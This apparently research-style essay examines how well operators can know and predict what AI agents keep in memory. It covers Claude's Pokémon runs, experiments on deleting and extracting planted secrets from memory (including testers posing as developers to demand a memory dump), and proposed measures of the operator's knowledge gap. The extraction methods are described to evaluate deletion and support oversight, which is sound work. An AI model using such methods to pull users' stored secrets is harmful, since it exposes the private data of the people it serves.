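A short memory store can still mislead a reader. Fable 5 threw seven balls in a row without catching a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, then changed the timing of its button presses and caught it immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. A single success could easily be a coincidence, and a reader would need the game log to know that the rule was based on only one.

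### One wrong note on Mount Moon

In another *Pokémon* run, a false note affected play for a long time. The player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with an entrance on the west side and an exit on the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto an earlier road, with no way to climb back up. Claude navigated by a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, and wrongly recorded that the building was on the east side. When it left the building, it declared that it had crossed the mountain and marked Mount Moon as done.

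A few steps later, Claude fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had only walked too far west and had been on the correct side all along. 机器之心 reports that it fell back three times, suggested stopping, and received an automatic reply telling it to continue. It retreated to an earlier town and had not reached the next city when the run ended.

Anthropic then ran its dreaming process on the folder that contained the mistake. Claude compared the notes with the session records, found the error and rewrote the notes. With the corrected notes it walked straight back to the mountain and reached the city.

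This experiment comes closer than the others to tracing an influence, because it changes stored material and observes what follows. But it is only one pair of runs, and dreaming may have altered other notes as well as the false one.

An operator who knew the map could have spotted the error in the note and then predicted the strange route in some detail. Without knowing the map, an operator would have seen a confident statement about a building and later notes that agreed with it. Claude had reasoned from the first note to reach the later ones, so they did not independently confirm it, and the operator would have needed the session record to find out whether it was correct.

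Newer models write memories that are easier for operators to check. In the database tests, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unverified guesses. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked, and most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and the reason for trusting it. An operator can use that reason to judge the rule without searching the transcripts, provided the reason is accurate. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, also lists higher average scores with memory than without it, at 0.838 versus 0.655 for Opus 5.5 and 0.833 versus 0.644 for Sonnet 5.5.

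Written policies on what an agent may store can make its memory less useful. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. An operator might like such a rule because it keeps the store short and easy to review, but the agent would lack much of what it had learned.

### More sessions and more rewriting

The Pokémon comparison changed both the model and the memory store. Another Anthropic experiment kept the model the same and varied how much work went into the memory. Opus 5 agents built a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal documents of a software company. Answers based on the wiki met 13% of the marking criteria for 25 questions after 2 dreaming sessions, and 48% after 128. Answers that used both the wiki and a search tool met 61% of the criteria, compared with 53% for search alone.

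The scores measure the quality of the answers, not the operator's knowledge, which could have increased or decreased over the same period. A well-organised wiki might help a new employee as much as it helped Claude, but it can also become longer than its sources. In a smaller test, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes, so a person would have saved time by reading the originals.

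When several agents rewrite the same material at once, they can also remove parts of it without leaving a trace. In a simulated company acquisition, agents working in parallel filled in a shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. Legal briefs based on the table contained 41 of the 57 facts they needed. After Claude revised its own instructions, a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. Lorica reports that this version captured all 57 facts. A lawyer reading the first table would have seen nothing obviously wrong, because a missing term looks the same as one that was never in the contract.

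Adding entries without ever rewriting them also causes problems. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added entries scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An add-only memory keeps old facts beside new ones, so an operator could read both versions of a customer's address and still not know which one the agent would use.

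Together, these tests don't establish how behaviour changes as memory grows, let alone how transparency does. PyTorchKR points out that even Anthropic's own experiments differ in models, data and scoring, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. Across these tests, the same amount of memory can help or harm depending on who wrote it, how recently anyone checked it and whether it reaches the model at the right moment. The number of entries would therefore be a weak basis for predicting how any of these systems will behave.

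### The forecasts nobody collected

The existing experiments could test transparency with a small addition. People would predict what the system would do before seeing its answer, and some of them would read the relevant memory first.

| Experiment | Question for the operator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | Will the agent advise installing the patch now or waiting? | People who read only the self-description, and people who also read the memory |
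| Jain and colleagues | Will the assistant say that I was in the wrong? | Users who have read their memory profile, and users who have not |
| Feng and colleagues | Will the suggested dish contain peanuts? | People who have seen the assistant recall the allergy, and people who have not |
| Anthropic's Mount Moon run | Which way will the agent walk? | People who read the notes alone, and people who also have the map |

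The two halves of such a test could give opposite results. Readers of Tallam's store might predict the brisk advice almost perfectly, so the knowledge gap would be small despite a large change in behaviour. People who had just watched an assistant recall a peanut allergy might predict its behaviour less accurately than people who knew nothing about its memory, because they would wrongly expect it to leave the peanuts out.

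## Experiments on deleting what a system has stored

An operator who deletes an entry normally expects that the system no longer holds the information and will not use it. Deletion experiments can treat this expectation as the operator's forecast, so they do not need to collect one. The forecast is wrong if a copy survives in a summary, search index or cache.

The experiments below test whether deleted information can still be recovered. They don't measure what operators believe about the deletion, and an operator who knows about backups may expect some copies to remain.

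### Planted codes

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted three invented secrets in each of a set of chat histories. For example, a user's message would mention that a private session token was XQ7-VIOLET-3829. About 5.6 billion such codes are possible, so a model that repeats one exactly has almost certainly taken it from memory.

Each code starts in the raw tier, which holds the user's own messages. In one setting the agent stores these messages as they are. In the other two, a model reduces each session to key personal facts or to a single sentence. These summaries form a second tier, which contains a code only if the summariser copies it there. For each question, the system retrieves the one, three or six passages that most resemble it.

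The researchers then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as developers demanding a dump of its memory. The extraction rate is the share of codes that the model repeated word for word.

The Forgetting Residue Score (FRS) applies the same measurement after a deletion, separately for each tier:

FRS(tier) = average extraction rate from that tier after deletion

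FRS(worst) = the larger of FRS(raw) and FRS(summary)

Suppose that after a deletion, testers can recover none of 100 codes from the raw messages but 20 from the summaries. The two tiers score 0 and 0.20, so the worst-tier score is 0.20. Averaging the tiers would give 0.10 and make the deletion look more complete than it was.

### Five deletion methods

Chen and colleagues compared four ways of deleting a code with doing nothing, using Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The table gives the worst-tier score for each model when the agent stored raw messages and when it stored key facts.

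| Method | What it does | Raw messages (Gemma / GPT) | Key facts (Gemma / GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Leaves both tiers alone | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Raw record only | Removes the code from the message | 0 / 0 | 0.21 / 0.22 |
| Raw record and new summary | Also summarises the cleaned session again | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Full purge | Removes the code from every tier and drops entries left empty | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
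| Redaction marker | Replaces the code with a marker in every tier | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

After deleting only the raw record, about 20% of codes were still recoverable from summaries, roughly the same share as with no deletion. The share was low in both cases because the summariser had already dropped most of the codes. When a summary did contain a recoverable code, deleting the original message made no measurable difference.

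The deletion tests found no failures, but they used only 50 chat histories. If each counts as one trial, a true failure rate of up to about 6% could still produce that result. The researchers also knew the exact string to remove, whereas a user who wants an assistant to forget a divorce has no exact string to specify.

The result for re-summarising has also changed. In an earlier abstract, which the ICML machine learning conference still displays, Chen and colleagues reported that only the full purge and the redaction marker reached zero. In the July 2026 version, they add re-summarising to the successful methods but don't explain the change.

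### A door code and its three copies

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give an example with more layers. Alice gives her assistant a new door code, 74200. The same evening the agent summarises the day and also stores a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". A week later it uses the summary to write an entry in Alice's profile. If all three copies contain the code, the five methods should have these results:

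| Method | Message | Separate fact | Day's summary | Profile entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Code remains | Code remains | Code remains | Code remains |
| Raw record only | Code gone | Code remains | Code remains | Code remains |
| Raw record and new summary | Code gone | Code gone, if rewritten too | Code gone | Code remains, unless the system also rebuilds the profile |
| Full purge | Code gone | Code gone | Code gone | Code gone |
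| Redaction marker | Marker | Marker | Marker | Marker |

The profile entry is a copy of a copy, and Chen and colleagues' two tiers did not include one. Re-summarising Monday's messages does not correct a profile written the following week. If the summariser also reads the old profile, it could put the code back into the new summary.

A purge and a marker both remove the code, but only the marker lets Alice see that the store once held a door code and that someone removed it. That helps if she later wants to know why the agent let a courier in. A purge is better if the code's existence was itself secret.

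Both methods also depend on finding every copy. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) split secret codes into labelled parts, stored the parts in separate records and gave the model the rule for joining them. No record contained the whole code, yet models reconstructed it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. A search for 74200 would likewise miss a summary that gave the digits in words.

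### Summaries leak less but are harder to search

Summarising reduced the number of codes anyone could extract. The ICML abstract reports a reduction of 76% for Gemma and 64% for GPT-4o mini. The current version, which uses 500 histories, reports about 60% for both models. With key facts instead of raw messages, the average extraction rate fell from 0.73 to 0.29 for Gemma and from 0.70 to 0.28 for GPT-4o mini.

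Personalisation declined only slightly. The agent's accuracy on questions about the user fell by about five percentage points for Gemma and four for GPT-4o mini. By a stricter count of individual facts, the drop for Gemma was at most two points. Compressing each session to one sentence cut extraction to 0.02 for GPT-4o mini but only to 0.27 for Gemma, so an operator cannot assume that a shorter summary is always safer.

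However, summaries lose random codes more easily than ordinary facts. In the same tests, Gemma's recall of exact strings fell as summaries became shorter, while its recall of facts that could be paraphrased hardly changed. A summariser that drops XQ7-VIOLET-3829 may well keep "was diagnosed with diabetes in March". For such facts, deleting only the original message would probably leave a copy more than 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exact-match test cannot detect paraphrases.

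Summarising can therefore protect a secret and still widen the knowledge gap. Because the store holds the model's summary instead of the operator's own words, an operator who searches for what they remember typing may find nothing and conclude that the system no longer holds the information.

Using a search by meaning to choose what to delete helps, but it can remove too much. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tested a system that deletes every message sufficiently similar to a request. With a fairly broad search, the model still answered 9% of questions about facts the user wanted deleted, and its accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. When the search was broad enough to remove nearly all the unwanted facts, accuracy on the facts to keep was only 25.8%.

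### Asking the assistant whether it has forgotten

A user can most easily check a deletion by asking the assistant about the deleted fact, but Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *MemCut* that the answer can be misleading. They wrote 456 fictional secrets into long conversations and surrounded each with about eight ordinary messages that together revealed it. One secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. The surrounding messages mentioned the contract, the firm's owner and the couple's dinner.

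The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, along with everything derived from it. They then measured recovery in two ways. Native recovery means that the model answers correctly using the system's own retrieval. Residual recovery means that the same model answers correctly when it receives all the surviving evidence. The difference gives what they call the hidden-risk share:

hidden-risk share = (residual recovery − native recovery) / residual recovery

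After that first deletion, residual recovery was between 85% and 99% across five memory designs and four models. These rates are high largely because the researchers wrote the evidence to reveal the secret without the original message. In the next step, which is more informative, a language model chose ten more messages to delete from the twenty that retrieval suggested. The right ten deletions would have protected any secret, but residual recovery remained between 39% and 76%.

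With a DeepSeek model, one design that stores messages word for word had a native recovery of 10.3% and a residual recovery of 44.3% after this cleanup. The hidden-risk share was (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3, or 77%, up from under 10% before any deletion. The cleanup removed some of the evidence, but it also made the assistant's silence a much less reliable sign that the rest was gone. The cleanup missed evidence mainly because retrieval left many of the messages that needed deleting out of the twenty suggestions.

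This counts as a failed deletion if the operator wanted the fact forgotten, but not if they wanted only the one message removed. In that second case, they may be glad to keep the contract and the dinner.

Stored images can also reveal a deleted fact. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) deleted an invented user's preference for diving in warm tropical water, together with the images linked to it. A model still inferred the preference from other images, including a dive watch and a coral reef. Direct questions recovered under 1% of deleted facts from the systems that removed text entries, but models could infer 18.3% from the remaining text and 12.0% from the remaining images. Nearly half of the facts that leaked through images could not be inferred from the text, so a user who reviewed only the text entries would have missed them.

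When Ohrimenko asked a model with an ordinary conversation memory to forget facts about fictional authors, its accuracy on those facts rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because each request restated the fact and placed it closer to the question that followed.

Refusals are no better as evidence that a code is gone from memory. GPT-4o mini never revealed a code to the researchers posing as developers, even when the code was in its memory and a direct question would retrieve it.

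### Tracking copies, and what it costs

If a system records which messages the model saw when it wrote each memory entry, it can use those records to delete everything that might contain a given fact. Ohrimenko's system does this for conversations. In a test with 100 invented people, it reduced correct answers about deleted facts from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 2% that a model with no memory got right by guessing. When a model with memory was only asked to forget the facts, it still answered 96% or more correctly.

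As a stronger control, Saleh and colleagues paired each agent that learned a secret and then deleted the source message with a matching agent that had never seen the secret. A single question recovered the secret from about two-thirds of the first group and none of the second. When the system removed or rebuilt every summary linked to the deleted message, recovery fell to zero. The summaries in this experiment were just old messages joined together, so each was certain to contain the secret, and the links were complete by design. In real systems, summaries are less predictable and the records of their sources may have gaps.

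Following every link can also delete a great deal that nobody asked to remove. Ameur and colleagues give a simple approximation. If an entry draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the entry survives with probability

(1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of messages should remove about 4% of entries that draw on four messages each, and about 77% of entries that draw on 147. The measured rates were close, at 3.8% for four-message windows and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions. The system can rewrite the lost entries from the remaining messages, but the operator then has new text to check.

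Correcting an entry also requires choosing the right one. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested thirteen memory configurations on 385 difficult cases. Stores that used fixed rules passed at most 5% of cases where the same identifier appeared in different formats. Using a language model when writing entries solved those cases but did not help with similar identifiers such as alice@x and alice.smith@x. Using a model at the moment of deletion raised the overall pass rate from 63–68% to about 92%. A case passed if the right text and none of the wrong text appeared among the top ten results, so a pass did not prove that the old text was gone from storage.

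### How closely the tests resemble products

In laboratory pipelines, as in commercial assistants, the same information can exist in several places. Ohrimenko gives examples from three products. After being asked to forget a fact, ChatGPT brought it up in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot used a fact that was no longer among its saved memories, because the chat history still contained it. In Gemini, deleting the messages that named a user's city left replies from which the city could be worked out. These single demonstrations do not show how often deletion fails, but the Copilot case shows where the surviving copy was.

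Some of the tested software is in real use. Ameur and colleagues read the code of Mem0 and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. In a separate experiment, they had a language model write the memory of ten long conversations. With access to all the files and current keys, which is far more than a normal user has, they recovered 70 of 71 secrets after an ordinary deletion. A copy in a history table need not affect any answer, so the operator could be wrong about what the system holds and still predict its answers correctly.

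In other ways, the tests are simpler than products. Chen and colleagues used two small models, random codes and histories of at most six summarised sessions, and they did not examine caches. A commercial assistant may draw on years of chats, files and connected apps, and its developer may have better deletion tools than the researchers built.

The main experiment also removes the original message first and then checks whether the summary survives, which is the reverse of the order many users follow. Users may delete only the memory entry, and a consolidation job that later reads the old conversation could recreate that entry. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for removing information from AI systems, notes that Chen and colleagues did not test whether deleted information returns over time.

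## Quantities that could express the gap

The Forgetting Residue Score measures how much deleted information testers can still recover. None of the studies described so far produced a comparable measure of what an operator does not know about a memory store in daily use, but four quantities come close to one. Coverage is the share of entries the operator knows about, and influence is how much an entry changes what the system does. The prediction gap compares the operator's forecasts with those of a forecaster who has the whole store. Drift compares how far the system has changed with how much of that change the operator could see.

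Influence and drift come from published research. Coverage and the prediction gap, as defined below, are proposals that combine older tools from psychology and information theory. Their worked examples use invented numbers.

### Coverage

An operator who knows 150 of the 200 entries in a store has a coverage of 75%. People's own estimates are unreliable, so coverage has to be measured with a test. The tester mixes real entries with false ones and asks the operator which are in the store. Without the false entries, someone who always answered "yes" would get a perfect score.

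Let h be the share of real entries the operator accepts and f the share of false ones. If the operator accepts unfamiliar real entries as often as false ones, then coverage C satisfies

h = C + (1 − C) × f

and therefore

C = (h − f) / (1 − f)

Psychologists have long used this correction for guessing in tests of recognition memory. An operator who accepts 160 of 200 real entries and 40 of 200 false ones has h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, which gives (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 75%. A test with 50 items of each kind would have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, so it could detect a fall from 75% to 40% but not to 70%.

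Good false items are hard to write. A user in Madrid can reject "The user lives in Oslo" without knowing anything about the store. Better false items are true facts about the user that the assistant never saved or, for a company's agent, real facts about the business that are missing from its notes. People who have never seen the store should also take the test, and should score close to zero. As a similar precaution in their test of AI systems, Feng and colleagues put their 1,000 recall questions to four models that had no conversation history, and all four scored below 3%.

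Du uses "coverage" differently, to mean how many of the facts relevant to a task the memory system captures. A memory store could score perfectly on this measure even if its operator had never opened it.

Simple coverage counts every entry equally, which can make an operator look well informed. Suppose only 10 of the 200 entries ever change an answer, and the operator knows 4 of them. Coverage of the entries that matter is 40%, although overall coverage is still 75%. A weighted version takes this into account:

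weighted coverage = Σ wᵢkᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here kᵢ is 1 if the operator knows entry i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the entry's influence. The weights can give different scores to two operators who each know four of the ten entries. If one entry has nine times the influence of each of the others, an operator who knows that entry and three others scores 12/18, or 67%, while an operator who knows four of the minor ones scores 4/18, or 22%.

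Consolidation also distorts the unweighted figure. If the system merges 100 entries the operator knows into 10 that the operator also knows, coverage falls from 75% (150 of 200) to 55% (60 of 110), even though the operator is just as well informed. Weighting helps if each merged entry has about as much influence as the combined entries it replaced.

However, an entry with no influence can still matter to the person it describes. A patient would want to know that an assistant had stored a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis never affected an answer. Both versions of coverage are therefore worth reporting. Neither measures whether the operator understands what an entry does. The user who wrongly expects the assistant to leave out peanuts, for example, does know that it has recorded a peanut allergy. Coverage also can't be calculated for memory stored in a model's weights, because there are no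 entries to list.

### Influence

The usual way to measure an entry's influence is to remove it, run the same task again and compare the results, a method called leave-one-out. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, define the effect of a memory m on a task t as

ΔU(m, t) = R(t | F with m) − R(t | F)

where R is the score for the answer and F is a fixed set of other memories that the model sees both times. In their main experiment, the memories were records of web pages an agent had visited, and each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if not.

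A change in score can miss a change in behaviour, because two different wrong answers both score zero. For transparency, it is better to compare how often the system gives each possible answer. One standard way to do this is to take half the sum of the differences:

influence of entry i on task x = ½ Σₐ | p(a | x, M) − p(a | x, M without i) |

The result runs from 0, when the entry makes no difference, to 1, when the two sets of answers have nothing in common. Suppose the Singapore traveller's assistant leaves out bars in 95% of its replies about the team party with the note about quiet dinners in the store, and in 70% without it. The note's influence is then 0.25. It made some difference, but most replies would have left out bars anyway.

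Another version uses only the answer the user received. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) measures how far the log-probability of an answer falls when one piece of context is missing. For a reply without bars, the fall is log₂(0.95/0.70), or 0.44 bits. This version suits a user asking why the assistant gave a particular answer, while the first suits an operator who wants to know an entry's general effect.

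Both versions need repeated runs because a difference between two single answers may be due to chance (*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, 2024). In the traveller's case, about 33 runs with the note and 33 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For longer texts that do not fit simple categories, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts many answers into numerical representations of their meaning, then calculates how far the whole set has shifted and whether chance could explain the shift. *ConMem* (2026) separately checks whether the second answer made real use of the memory. If it did not, the method classes the memory's effect as neutral, even if one answer is better than the other.

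Even settings meant to make a model's output repeatable do not remove all the noise. When Yang, Yan and colleagues sent 1,124 identical requests again a day later, 82 answers received a different score. Moving a memory to another place in the model's input changed 10% of their verdicts on whether it had helped, hurt or done nothing. Memories paired with randomly chosen questions helped in 11.8% of the cases the model would otherwise have got wrong and hurt in 14.5% of those it would have got right. Some of this effect probably came from adding any text at all. A careful test would therefore replace the missing entry with irrelevant text of the same length, a control the experiment did not include.

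An entry's influence also depends on the task. Yang, Yan and colleagues found that 165 of 1,889 stored page visits contained the specific answer to at least one of 75 questions, and 119 of those answered exactly one. To get a single weight wᵢ for an entry, a researcher has to average its influence over many tasks and decide how much each task counts. If common tasks count most, an entry that affects only a rare permission check will have almost no weight. An operator who worries about serious mistakes could instead count tasks by the harm an error would cause.

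### Entries that act together

Leave-one-out can fail badly when two memories have the same effect. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how some dogs reacted to snow. The dogs were confused, but two planted memories describe them as excited. The model always answers correctly with neither planted memory and always fails with one or both. Removing only one therefore leaves the answer wrong, so each planted memory has a measured influence of zero.

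Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it, solve this problem. Imagine adding the memories one at a time in every possible order, and recording how much the outcome changes as each one arrives. An entry's Shapley value is its average change:

ψᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(earlier entries and i) − v(earlier entries) ]

Here v is the outcome, such as the probability of a correct answer. Whichever false memory is added first lowers v from 1 to 0, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of −½. The values of all entries always add up to the total effect of the memories.

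Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when two entries matter only in combination. Suppose an agent delays an invoice because one note says that Priya must approve large payments and another says that she is away until Monday. Removing either note ends the delay, so leave-one-out credits each with the whole delay, and the two influences add up to twice the real effect. Shapley values would again give each note half the credit.

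In each of *MeClear*'s 745 test cases, the agent had five memories available. Leave-one-out found 68.3% of the planted errors when one memory conflicted with the truth, but only 12.3% when two redundant ones did. Estimated Shapley values found 83.2% in both situations.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that one leave-one-out value takes two runs of the model, whereas the number of runs needed for exact Shapley values grows as 2ⁿ for n entries. Five retrieved entries have 32 combinations, which is manageable, but a store of 200 has about 10⁶⁰. Yang, Sun and colleagues avoided running every combination by sampling 16 orders of the five memories. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can fail when a model's answers vary from run to run, so the sampling also needs repeated or cached answers.

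Leave-one-out also takes many runs. At 33 per condition, testing 200 entries on one question would take 6,633. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in which the number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the input. For an error of about ε, that number grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε. The proof assumes that the model is "stable", roughly that the complicated joint effects of fading out parts of the input are small. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a small language model and found results consistent with this assumption. The method partly masks the model's attention and calculates gradients, so it suits a developer with access to the model's internals better than a company that can only send requests to it.

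*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that operators cannot work out how useful each memory is from existing logs, without extra runs, when the system retrieves the same number of entries every time, as many do. Suppose a system always retrieves two of four memories and succeeds 70% of the time with every pair. It might succeed 30% of the time with no memories and gain 20 points from each one, or succeed 50% of the time with none and gain only 10 from each. Both possibilities fit the log perfectly, and more episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them. Operators may be able to tell from the log which of two memories is more useful, but not how useful either is.

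Behnam found this problem in all 55 benchmark configurations examined. The remedy is to vary how many entries the system retrieves and to include relevant entries it has seldom used. On one pooled benchmark, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Operators could therefore learn more from a record of retrievals like the one MOSS keeps if the system sometimes deliberately changed its retrieval pattern.

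"Removing" an entry can also mean deleting it from the retrieved set or from the store. Yang, Sun and colleagues delete one item from the retrieved set and hold the rest fixed, which shows how that text affected that answer. Deleting the entry from the store and running retrieval again shows what would happen if the operator deleted it today. Another entry may then take its place, perhaps a summary containing the same fact. Neither test shows what would have happened if the system had never stored the entry, because the entry may have influenced months of earlier actions that left their own notes.

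An entry's influence does not depend on how much the operator knows about it, so influence can measure the gap only when combined with a test of the operator's knowledge. Weighted coverage is one way to combine them. A more direct way would be to show operators an answer and the memory store, ask them which entries shaped the answer, and calculate how much of the measured influence comes from the entries they chose.

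### The prediction gap

An operator who understands a system should be able to forecast what it will do. But some behaviour is random, so even a perfectly informed forecaster will make mistakes. The operator's error rate alone is therefore not a fair measure of their understanding. The prediction gap is the operator's error rate minus that of a reference forecaster who sees the whole memory store.

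Before each task, both forecasters assign a probability to every action the system might take. Once it has acted, each receives a loss equal to −log₂ of the probability they gave to the action it took. A forecaster who gave that action probability 1 loses nothing, one who gave it ½ loses one bit, and one who gave it ¼ loses two. The prediction gap is then

G = operator's average loss − reference forecaster's average loss

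Suppose the reference forecaster gives the system's actual action a probability of 0.9 throughout. In the first month the operator gives it 0.8, so the gap is log₂(0.9/0.8), or 0.17 bits. After six months the operator gives it only 0.6, and the gap has risen to log₂(0.9/0.6), or 0.58 bits. The system has become less predictable to its operator, although someone who has its memory can predict it as well as before.

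*PlugMem* (2026) uses a similar ratio to measure how much a memory helps an agent. It divides the agent's probability of choosing the best action with the memory by its probability of doing so without it. This ratio compares the agent with itself, whereas the prediction gap compares two observers of the same agent.

There are two reasons to use logarithmic loss. First, forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. Second, *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) proves that, apart from a change of scale, it is the only loss that measures the benefit of extra information in a way that satisfies a basic consistency rule. Under this rule, roughly, simplifying the data without losing anything relevant cannot increase the benefit.

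### What the prediction gap has to do with information

Let A be the system's action, M its memory store, X the task, and K what the operator knows. Under ideal conditions the prediction gap equals the conditional mutual information

I(A; M | X, K) = H(A | X, K) − H(A | X, K, M)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about the action. The formula gives how much this uncertainty would fall if someone who already knew the task and everything the operator knows also learned the full contents of memory.

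*Divide-and-Remember* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of quantity for robots. It looks for the memory that carries the most information about the right action beyond what the robot's camera currently shows. The formula measures what memory does for the robot and has no term for a human observer. With K added, it would measure what the operator is missing.

The prediction gap equals this information only if four assumptions hold:

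1. The operator turns their knowledge into the best probabilities it allows.
2. The reference forecaster does the same with the whole store.
3. The operator's knowledge affects the action only through the task and the store, so the reference forecaster loses nothing by not having it.
4. The average covers the range of tasks, stores and operators that the researcher wants to describe. With a single store the gap still has a meaning, but it describes that store only.

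Real people will break the first assumption, and the effect is easy to write down:

G = I(A; M | X, K) + operator's avoidable error − reference forecaster's avoidable error

Avoidable error is the extra loss from giving worse probabilities than one's information supports. The example above contains some, because a forecaster who gives the actual action a probability of 0.9 every time is always right and should have been more confident. If there were two possible actions and all the forecasts were well calibrated, so that events given 90% happened 90% of the time, the reference forecaster's average loss would be 0.47 bits and the operator's would rise from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. The gap would grow from 0.25 to 0.50 bits, and it would equal the mutual information.

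Under the third assumption, the total effect of memory on behaviour also splits into two parts:

I(A; M | X) = I(A; K | X) + I(A; M | X, K)

The first part is what the operator can foresee, and the second is the gap. Suppose an agent writes its reports in either euros or dollars, each equally likely as far as an outsider can tell, and memory alone decides which. Memory accounts for one bit. An operator who predicts the currency with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time, foresees 0.53 bits, which leaves a gap of 0.47 bits. For the shop owner who asked for one-page reports and got them, there is almost no gap, however much the instruction changed the reports. The gap can also widen without the operator losing any knowledge, because memory may come to control more of what the system does.

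In practice, nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for a large language model. *InfoMem* (2026) explains that this would require the full joint distribution of questions, memories and answers, and uses a score for individual cases instead. Forecasting losses avoid the problem because researchers only have to record the forecast probabilities and the outcomes.

### Who should be the reference forecaster

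The best forecaster of an agent with a given memory is a copy of the agent with the same memory. Researchers could freeze the memory, run the copy 100 times on a task in a safe environment, and use the frequency of each action as its probability. They could also ask a person to read the entire memory and make forecasts without running the copy.

Using both the reader and the copy would show where the gap comes from. Suppose the operator assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action the system actually takes, the reader assigns 0.7 and the copy assigns 0.9. Reading the store would remove log₂(0.7/0.6), or 0.22 bits, of the total gap of 0.58 bits. The other log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.36 bits, would remain because a reader cannot tell what the entries will do. In this example, a better memory viewer would close only about 38% of the gap. The second part should be large if operators can read entries but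 can't tell what effects they will have, and the first part should grow if entries accumulate faster than operators can review them.

A person reading a store is limited by time and skill, and information theory has a version of the formula for limited forecasters. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much a new source of information reduces the lowest loss achievable by any predictor in a specified family (simple statistical models, for example), given what the predictor already had. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) warns that this measure describes the best predictor in the family, not the one in use. A brilliant reader might learn a lot from a store from which the real operator would learn nothing. Actual readers could even do worse after reading, as in the peanut example, so a measured difference between two people can be negative even though mutual information never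 is.

The researchers must also specify what each forecaster may see. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) notes that every limit on forecasting depends on the declared set of information. The gap measures what the operator can find out in the time available if they may open the settings page during the test, and what they remember if they may not. Researchers must also choose whether to ask about the system's behaviour now or in a month. Pacchiardi and colleagues want forecasts of how a system will develop, which add uncertainty about what it will have stored by then.

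If an operator gives an action a probability of zero and it then happens, the loss is infinite, and so is the average. For a choice between two actions, limiting forecasts to between 1% and 99% caps each loss at 6.6 bits.

### Forecasts, confidence and understanding

Asking operators how predictable a system seems would be easier than collecting their forecasts, but the answers can be misleading. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) developed a six-question scale for such ratings. People's scores helped predict whether their forecasts would be correct. However, explanations changed how predictable a system felt without making forecasts more accurate, and added randomness made forecasts worse without making the system feel less predictable. A developer who added an explanation to every memory entry could therefore improve the survey results without narrowing the gap.

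People's forecasts can also be both informative and biased. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted how strongly their instructions would bring out various traits in a chatbot. Their predictions of empathy correlated fairly well with the measured values (0.68), but they generally overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. A correlation would not reveal an error that always runs in the same direction, but logarithmic loss would penalise it.

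People can predict a system's behaviour well without understanding why it behaves as it does. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested 1,250 people. Those whose explanation of an algorithm fully matched its real objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. But only 11% of participants had an explanation that matched highly or completely, and 8% reached at least 80% accuracy with one that matched poorly or not at all. An operator like those 8% would have a small prediction gap until the system met a situation where the wrong and right explanations led to different forecasts. The test tasks should therefore include unusual ones, and researchers should report those results separately from results on routine work.

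### Drift

The measures so far describe one moment at a time. Tallam looks at change between two dates. Across the five layers of Tallam's framework, total drift from time t₀ to time t₁ is

D(t₀, t₁) = Σ αₗ dₗ

where dₗ is the distance that layer l has moved and αₗ is how much the layer matters for safety. An operator sees only part of the agent's state, written O(x), which may include logs, visible files and behaviour. Observable drift is the distance that this visible part has moved:

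D_obs(t₀, t₁) = d_O(O(x at t₀), O(x at t₁))

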